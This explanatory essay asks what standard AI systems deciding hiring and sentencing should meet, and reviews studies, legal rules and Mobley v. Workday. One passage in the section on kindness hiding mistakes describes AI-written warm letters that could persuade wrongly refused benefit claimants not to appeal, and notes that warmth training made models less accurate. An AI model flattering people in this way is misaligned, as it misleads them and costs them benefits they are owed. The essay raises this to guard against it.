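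*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated AI-written replies as more compassionate than replies from trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which were which. This result and the seemingly opposite one from Rubin's team can both be true, because Ovsyannikova's experiment compared different texts, while Rubin's varied who people thought had written them. AI replies can lose something from their label and still be rated higher because the writing is better. Ovsyannikova's participants were also judging replies to other people, and someone who has just lost her benefits might react differently.

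These experiments tested emotional support rather than explanations of decisions, but they suggest that an AI system should avoid claiming to share a person's feelings. A rejection letter to the payroll applicant could say that her score on the overtime exercise was below the required mark, that her two years of caring for her father did not count against her, and how to have the decision checked. This would show that the system had processed her circumstances, without claiming that it felt sad about them.

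### When kindness hides a mistake

Coglianese cites procedural justice research, which finds that how an authority treats people affects whether they see its decisions as legitimate. That is a reason to treat people well, but good treatment could also lead them to accept a decision they should challenge.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 20 people, and ten of them appeal and win after receiving a curt letter. If a kinder letter had persuaded five of those ten not to appeal, complaints would have fallen and satisfaction might have risen, but five more people would have lost benefits they were owed.

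The same risk exists with human officials, but an agency can send an AI-written letter to everyone and adjust the wording until complaints drop. So it should not judge letters by complaints or satisfaction alone. Each letter should give the reason for the decision and explain how to challenge it before offering any sympathy. The agency should also use separate systems to write the letter and decide the claim, since training language models to sound warm has made them less accurate.

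An agency could test its refusal letters by randomly sending people either a plain version or a kind one. Independent reviewers would then re-examine a sample of the refusals, including those that nobody appealed, to identify people who were wrongly refused. If those people appealed less often after the kind letter, the agency would need to rewrite it, however much people liked it.

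## What standard should AI decision systems meet?

An employer or a court that wants to know whether an AI system is good enough has to compare it with something. McCallum's AI judge looks attractive beside a Crown Court where people wait years for trial, but less so beside the same court with twice as many judges. There are four main candidates for the benchmark:

- **The typical human decider** is the interviewer or judge who would otherwise take the decision.
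- **The best structured procedure** is the most accurate method people could realistically use, such as a panel that asks every applicant the same questions and averages independent ratings.
- **Fixed requirements** don't depend on how any human performs. A maximum error rate is an example.
- **An ideal** is the decision that someone with all the facts and the right values would take.

The typical human is a natural benchmark because that is who will decide if the organisation changes nothing. But human decision-makers vary a lot, as the survey of 208 federal judges found, and the typical one may set a very low standard. On Sackett and colleagues' estimates, an AI system with a validity of 0.25 would do better than an ordinary unstructured interview (0.19) but much worse than a structured one (0.42). An employer that compared the system only with its current unstructured interviews would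 buy the software, even though switching to structured interviews would help more.

The best alternative may involve little human judgment. Dawes's equal-weight formulas predicted better than many experts, so a firm should also check whether its expensive model predicts better than a simple formula, such as the sum of three test scores.

### Can a court measure improvement without an ideal?

In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao considers an algorithm that would predict what a local judge would regard as a proportionate sentence. He later argued, in a book on AI and sentencing edited by Jesper Ryberg and Julian Roberts, that people should compare such systems with present practice, which already has problems with fairness and transparency. No court has ever achieved the ideal that critics use to reject these systems.

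Another chapter in the book, *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, replies that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing what it is supposed to move towards. Chiao could partly answer this objection by pointing out that an algorithm that always gives the judges' average sentence has the same bias as the judges but no noise. Its mean squared error therefore can't be larger than theirs, whatever the right sentence is.

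The problem comes from squaring the errors. Suppose the burglar deserves two years, and half of the judges would give him two while the other half would give him four. The algorithm gives him three.

| | Judges | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2 | 1 |
| Average distance from the right sentence | 1 year | 1 year |
| Sentences that are exactly right | 50% | 0% |

The algorithm is better by one measure, no different by another, and much worse by a third. A court can therefore defend Chiao's comparison without knowing the right sentence, but it needs a view on whether one large injustice is worse than two small ones.

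Ryberg similarly argues in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that if disparity is unfair because offenders should get what they deserve, more uniform sentencing is not necessarily desirable. He also warns that a system trained on past sentences will have serious problems if those sentences were wrong.

The chapter that replies to Chiao compares judges and machines by legitimacy instead. A version on the Leiden Law Blog, *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine*, adds that a sentence communicates a moral message, which a human judge can deliver as one moral agent to another. If that is part of the ideal, a machine would fall short of it even if it chose the perfect sentence length. A judge who delivered the sentence carelessly would also fall short, and the post accepts that some judges communicate the message better than others.

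### Should machines have to explain themselves better than people do?

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers don't meet. A judge gives reasons for a sentence, but she can't describe the processes in her brain that produced it, and she may have thought of some of the reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues would ask a machine for the same kind of explanation people give each other, not for a full account of its inner workings.

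*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that suggest one source of the double standard. Participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending, looked for disease in an MRI scan or chose whom to hire from video interviews. They said they understood the human's process better.

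Bonezzi's team then asked another group to explain how the human or the algorithm would reach the decision before rating their understanding of it. Trying to explain lowered both ratings, but lowered the rating for the human more, and in some cases the gap between them disappeared. Further experiments suggested that people project their own way of deciding onto the expert. When participants first thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they said they understood the radiologist less, while their ratings for the algorithm stayed the same.

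The payroll applicant may trust her interviewer's reasoning because she can imagine making the decision herself, but the reasoning she imagines is her own. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that demanding more transparency from an accurate algorithm than from a less accurate human may harm society. Young replies that the public first needs clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in 2022, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Automated transport is one area they discuss. A good reason to agree is that people know roughly how other people fail. If a tired recruiter skims applications, her manager can guess which files to check. A language model may change its answer because someone moved a paragraph, without any sign of this in its fluent explanation. Engineers need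 to know something about how the system works before they can look for such faults.

Another, more practical argument for asking more of machines is that they are much easier to test. Spamann and Klöhn needed 55 minutes from each of 32 judges to find that sympathy could affect a ruling. A developer can run the same file through a model a thousand times overnight. If an easy test could reveal a harmful error, skipping it is hard to excuse, even if nobody could run a similar test on a judge.

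### When equal accuracy is not enough

An AI system that makes as many mistakes as the interviewers it replaces could still do more harm, because its mistakes may affect the same people every time.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made this argument in 2022. They think one employer's arbitrary choice may not wrong anyone, since an applicant has no general right to a non-arbitrary decision from each firm. But if many employers use the same arbitrary system, it can shut a person out of a whole field. In the earlier example of three payroll firms, the applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected by all three rose from 2.7% to 30% when the firms shared a system. The average number of wrong rejections stays the same, so the shared system would score no worse on an accuracy test than three separate interviewers.

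Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness. If each of ten firms interviewed a random tenth of the applicants below the system's cut-off, someone the system always misjudged would have a 65% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The firms would spend some time on weaker applicants, but they would find out how the people they usually reject perform, which would help with the selective labels problem.

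Sharing a system makes errors easier to correct. When a thousand interviewers each misjudge career breaks in their own way, nobody can correct them all, but a developer can fix a shared model once. But somebody must first find the fault, and a firm that sees only its own applicants may miss it.

A shared system is also easier to game. Applicants can prepare for interviews, but they can't learn the quirks of fifty recruiters they have never met. If a certain phrase raises a model's score, one person can discover it and sell it to other applicants. Once many of them use the phrase, it stops predicting anything, so a validity study done before the system's release may be out of date a year later.

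Responsibility also gets harder to assign. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over AI hiring software, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). An employer could reply that it didn't design the software and can't see how it works. Both may be telling the truth, which leaves a rejected applicant with nobody who will explain the result.

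### Requirements that someone can test

A fixed standard avoids arguments about which human to copy, provided that its terms are specific enough for a system to fail them.

| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Validity | Compare scores with a defensible criterion, such as ratings by supervisors who never saw the scores |
| Calibration | Check that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to have the predicted outcome |
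| Consistency | Submit the same case repeatedly, then reorder and reword it |
| Error rates by group | Among people who could do the job, compare the share of each group that the system rejects |
| Reasons | Change the fact given as the reason and see whether the decision changes |
| Appeal | Re-examine a random sample of decisions and count the mistakes that appeals missed |

No single test is enough. A tool that estimates a 10% risk of missing court for every defendant, in a county where 10% do, is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling defendants apart. GPT-4.1 applied the same legal approach every time in Posner and Saran's car accident case, but was wrong half the time.

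Consistency is still worth testing first because it sets a limit on validity. If the scores from two equally good wordings of the same cases correlate at *R*, validity can't exceed √*R*. A model whose scores correlate at only 0.16 across wordings can't have a validity above 0.4, so an employer could reject it without waiting a year for performance data.

The test of reasons is also easy to run. Suppose the payroll applicant's letter attributes her rejection to her score on the overtime exercise. The employer can raise that score in her file, change nothing else and run the system again. If the system still rejects her with a score that should have been enough, the letter was wrong. This check is stricter than those that human reasons normally face, and the reasons that judges gave in the war crimes appeal would probably have failed it.

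As the COMPAS dispute showed, a tool generally can't be fair to two groups in every sense at once. An organisation that compares error rates by group should therefore say in advance which kind of equality it is aiming for. Otherwise it can report whichever result looks better.

A court can check the validity and calibration of the forecasts that go into a sentence, such as the chance that the burglar's daughter will go into care, but not of the sentence as a whole. It can also test the sentence for consistency and publish the weight it gives each aim of punishment so that people can debate those weights.

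### One payroll job, three procedures

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for payroll jobs, 500 women and 500 men, and can invite 400 to the final stage. Suppose also that 200 people in each group could do the job well, and that we know who they are. The figures are invented, but the two panels' results roughly match validities of 0.19 and 0.42, and the AI system's results match a validity of about 0.36.

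| | Unstructured panel | Structured panel | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able people invited, out of 400 | 190 | 225 | 215 |
| Able women rejected, out of 200 | 115 | 90 | 105 |
| Able men rejected, out of 200 | 95 | 85 | 80 |
| Gap in rejection rates among able people | 10 points | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Women and men invited | 180 and 220 | 195 and 205 | 170 and 230 |
| Decisions that change on a second look | 35% | 20% | 3% |

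The AI system improves on the unstructured panel: it finds 25 more able people and rejects fewer able women and fewer able men. The gap between men and women grows only because men gain more. This may be because the system marks people down for career breaks. An employer who cares about how each group fares would switch to the AI system, while one who cares about the gap might hesitate.

The system does worse than the structured panel, missing ten more able people overall. Able women lose 15 places and able men gain five.

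Suppose the employer had set fixed requirements in advance: at least 200 able people invited, a gap of no more than five points, and no more than 25% of decisions changing on a second look. Only the structured panel would pass. If the last limit were 10%, nothing would pass, and the employer would still have to hire somebody, because fixed requirements can rule out a bad system but can't guarantee that a good one exists.

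No method meets the ideal. Even the structured panel turns away 175 people who could do the job. The ideal is useless as a pass mark, but the employer can use it to measure how much room is left for improvement.

The verdict also depends on money. If three interviewers spend 40 minutes with each applicant, the structured panel takes 2,000 hours of staff time. The employer might reasonably say it can't afford this, and use the AI system to choose 600 people for the panel to interview. It should then test the two together, since their separate results don't show how well the combination works.

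In real data, with only 200 able people in each group, the AI system's 12.5-point gap would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so this employer couldn't be confident that it was wider than the unstructured panel's. A vendor with thousands of clients could measure the system's gap far more precisely.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mostly sets fixed requirements. It classifies as high-risk the tools that screen and evaluate job applicants and those that help courts research facts and apply the law. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight among the requirements for high-risk systems. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't set a numerical threshold.

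As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply because the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system that reaches the market before that date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. An employer may therefore be able to keep using an old tool for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include most tools for courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

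Until then, applicants must rely mainly on older law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation's limits on fully automated decisions, and on the AI Act's ban on reading emotions at work.

The July amendment also made it easier to test for bias, though it doesn't require anyone to do so. A firm can't compare error rates by ethnicity or disability without recording who belongs to which group, and European data law restricts such records. According to Orrick, the amendment extends the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

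### What American law requires

American employment law compares selection procedures with each other. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits intentional discrimination based on race, sex and certain other characteristics, as well as *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without good reason. Title VII applies to AI tools as it does to any other selection procedure, according to the National Law Review.

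Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate suggests disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the payroll example, the AI system invites 34% of women and 46% of men, a ratio of 0.74, so it fails. The unstructured panel passes with a ratio of 0.82, although it rejects a larger number of able women than the AI system does. The rule compares selection rates without considering which candidates deserved to be selected, so it is easy to apply but sometimes misleading.

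Failing the rule doesn't decide a case. The employer can defend the practice as related to the job, and the applicant can then point to an alternative that works equally well with less disparity. Here, that would be the structured panel, and the parties would argue about whether something that takes 2,000 hours works "equally well". At this step, the law compares the employer's practice with the best available alternative rather than with the typical interviewer.

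The Trump administration is trying to narrow this area of law. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* describes a June 2026 opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. In it, the department's lawyers said the commission's disparate-impact guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. They said an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. That standard is much weaker than requiring evidence that scores predict performance.

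Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that Title VII itself would remain, and that private applicants and state agencies could still enforce it. Employers who have properly validated their tests would also lose the protection the guidelines give them.

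*Mobley v. Workday* will test how this law applies to a shared AI system. Derek Mobley says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools. Workday argued that it was not his employer, but the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its clients' agent, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a collective claim, and in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants sue over disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026).

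More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, and Lin will hear the motion on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Several of the arguments concern what anyone can measure. Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. But a system can disadvantage a group without data on who belongs to it. The applicants allege, for example, that the tools used employment gaps, which are often linked to illness. The payroll applicant's two years caring for her father would look the same in the data. The data the applicants obtained don't include ages, so, according to Workday, their expert did not analyse age.

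Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a weak comparison with the human benchmark, because most people who apply for any job don't get it. A useful comparison would measure how much more often older applicants failed than younger ones in each group of employers.

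Workday probably knows more about this than anyone. But according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data. So McCallum's claim that the machine's error rate is published isn't true of every machine, and a requirement to test for bias does little for applicants if only the vendor's lawyers see the results.

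Some states and cities have gone further than federal law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. Those audits compare selection rates or scores between groups, so they could flag the payroll system's ratio of 0.74 but couldn't show which rejected women could do the job.

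Colorado repealed its broader 2024 AI law before it took effect (Byte Back, 2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers* (Argento, Gordon and Wang) lists the new law's main duties as notifying applicants, providing a process for adverse decisions that includes human review, and keeping records for at least three years. The law also divides liability between developers and employers according to fault, and voids some contract terms that would shift the cost between them.

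### Can a person supervise the system?

Colorado's human review and the AI Act's human oversight both rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. People defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green argued that such policies can make matters worse, because they make flawed tools seem safe and let the agencies and vendors behind them blame front-line staff.

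The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of its mistakes, but also reverses a share *f* of its correct decisions. She reduces the number of errors only if:

**c × e > f × (1 − e)**

A human reviewer improves on an AI system's decisions only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, she has to catch its mistakes at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils correct decisions. If it is wrong in 2%, the ratio has to exceed 49. Oversight therefore gets harder as the system gets better, and reviewers also get less practice at spotting errors. The judge in the Dane County trial hardly changed decisions after seeing a risk tool's advice, and only a minority of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied improved on an algorithm.

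Some mistakes matter more than others, so errors should not all be counted equally. A reviewer may be worth having just to catch the rare "broken leg" case, in which the system lacks a decisive fact. A reviewer can also answer an applicant's questions and correct a mistaken identity. But a law that requires a human reviewer without testing what the reviewer achieves relies on the same human judgment that many of these systems were bought to improve.

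Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show that the proposed oversight works. This fits with the point in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* that risk tools inform decisions about people but do not make them. Publishing a tool's formula can't show whether the tool is fit for its purpose, because the outcome also depends on how the judge uses the score.

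An employer could test its reviewers by mixing 50 files with known mistakes and 450 correct ones into their normal work. If the reviewers caught 30 of the mistakes and reversed nine correct decisions, the review would be worth paying for. If they caught five and reversed 20, rejected applicants would get more accurate answers without the review, and the reviewers' time would be better spent on appeals.
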